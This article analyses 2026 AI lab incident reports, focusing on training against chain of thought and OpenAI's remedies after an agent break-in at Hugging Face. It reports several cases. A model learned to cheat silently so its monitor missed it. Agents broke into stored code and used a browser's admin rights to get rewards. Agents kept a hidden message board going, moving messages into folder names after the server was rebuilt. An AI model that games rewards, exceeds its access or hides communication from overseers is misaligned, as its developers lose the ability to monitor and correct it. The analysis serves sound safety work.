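If training lowers a model's score whenever an excuse appears in its chain of thought, the model may learn to hide its biased reasoning rather than correct it. Baker and colleagues tried something similar at OpenAI in 2025 with a model that cheated on programming tasks, penalising it when a monitor detected an intention to cheat in its reasoning. Under strong pressure from this penalty, the model learned to keep cheating without writing about it, and the monitor could no longer detect most of the cheating.

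Suppose a successful cheat earns 1 point, an honest attempt at a hard task earns 0.3 on average, and any mention of cheating loses 1 point. A model that cheats and says so earns nothing, one that works honestly averages 0.3, and one that cheats silently earns 1. The penalty removes the reward for cheating openly, but silent cheating still earns as much as before. The monitor also finds fewer problems, so the fix looks successful.

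A developer can create this pressure by accident if the program that scores a task has access to the model's reasoning. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises Anthropic for letting this happen more than once. The article speculates that many teams were building training tasks and nobody was responsible for checking all of them. It discusses auditing 100 random samples of exactly what the scoring programs receive, which would be cheap compared with training a model. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the commentator thezvi, says that Anthropic's risk report for August 2026 also covers the exposure of reasoning to grading.

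This matters for the evidence on biased reasoning, much of which Anthropic's classifiers found by reading what models wrote. A lower measured rate could mean that a model reasons better or that it writes down fewer excuses. The drop in harmful actions between Mythos 5 and the newer models is therefore more reassuring than the drop in biased reasoning, since a model cannot reduce its harmful actions just by writing less about them.

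Developers can still use the chain of thought to find faults in training, as long as they fix the task and don't score the reasoning. If an agent writes that it is guessing passwords because the login page is broken, an engineer can repair the page. Anthropic says it has fixed or removed many of the flawed tasks, mostly because of its regular monitoring. Another approach is OpenAI's confession training, which rewards honesty in a separate report.

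### OpenAI's changes after the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI found more direct evidence than Anthropic did that training had reinforced the behaviour behind its incident. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way into where the original was stored, copied the code and received a reward. In another, an agent had to give a social media post an exact update time, but the website had no way to set one. The agent discovered that its browser had administrator rights, used them to change the time, and was also rewarded.

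Such probing became more common during one of the training runs that contributed to the research model. Serious cases of unauthorised messaging between agents, such as sharing data they were not meant to share, rose sharply, though unauthorised messages overall did not become much more frequent.

The message board also began during training. In May 2026 an agent could not reach a protein database file it needed, so it left a note on the internal server asking other agents to upload it. Others found notes like this and added their own. OpenAI later rebuilt the server, which closed this channel but did not remove the habit of looking for another. In July, two days after the rebuild, instances of the research model, which OpenAI had trained during this period, started a new board and put their messages in folder names instead of files.

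Broken tasks made matters worse. The ExploitGym test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Removing or repairing impossible tasks would help without changing the model, but agents will also meet impossible tasks in ordinary work.

OpenAI's plan combines several remedies:

- **Environment:** High-risk work runs in isolated virtual machines with two separate layers of network controls and no direct or indirect route to the live internet.
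- **Monitoring:** AI monitors read agents' reasoning and actions during reinforcement learning and testing of its leading models. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding a problem.
- **Training:** Additional reward models discourage unsafe behaviour, and new training teaches agents to be wary of messages from unverified sources. OpenAI is also expanding the use of graders that reward an agent for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.
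- **Decisions:** Set levels of severity determine when staff must intervene in a training run, and a new protocol will specify who can pause work after an incident.

OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate is probably too favorable, because OpenAI improved its monitoring with the incident in mind. An alert is also useful only if someone acts on it, and in June the on-call staff had received one and advised that there was no need to stop the test. The more important change may be a rule that staff should pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. According to OpenAI's report, staff are responsible for this pause, and a system to stop tests when nobody responds was still in development. Fortune (2026) instead describes the pause as automatic.

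The training measures are harder to assess because OpenAI gives no comparison of models trained with and without them, and does not say whether the new reward models read the chain of thought. If they do, OpenAI could be training its models to hide the reasoning that its monitors rely on.

### Keeping old models available

Developers need old models, including unreleased ones, to test whether a fix has worked. Anthropic could compare the two branches of Mythos 5 because it had saved the model midway through training. It had also kept the early version of Claude Opus 4.6, so it could question that version about the January break-in, which came to light only in August.

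The training tasks are also worth keeping, along with the programs that scored them. Repairing a flawed task protects the next model, but an investigator has to train a model on the unrepaired version to find out whether it caused a bad habit. A developer can stop using the task and still store a copy.

Old models can be dangerous, especially those that investigators most want to study, but restricted storage and supervised tests on the developer's own computers would reduce the risk. Investigators should have access to an old model for at least as long as the developer uses other models trained from the same starting point, because those models may share any fault found in the old one.
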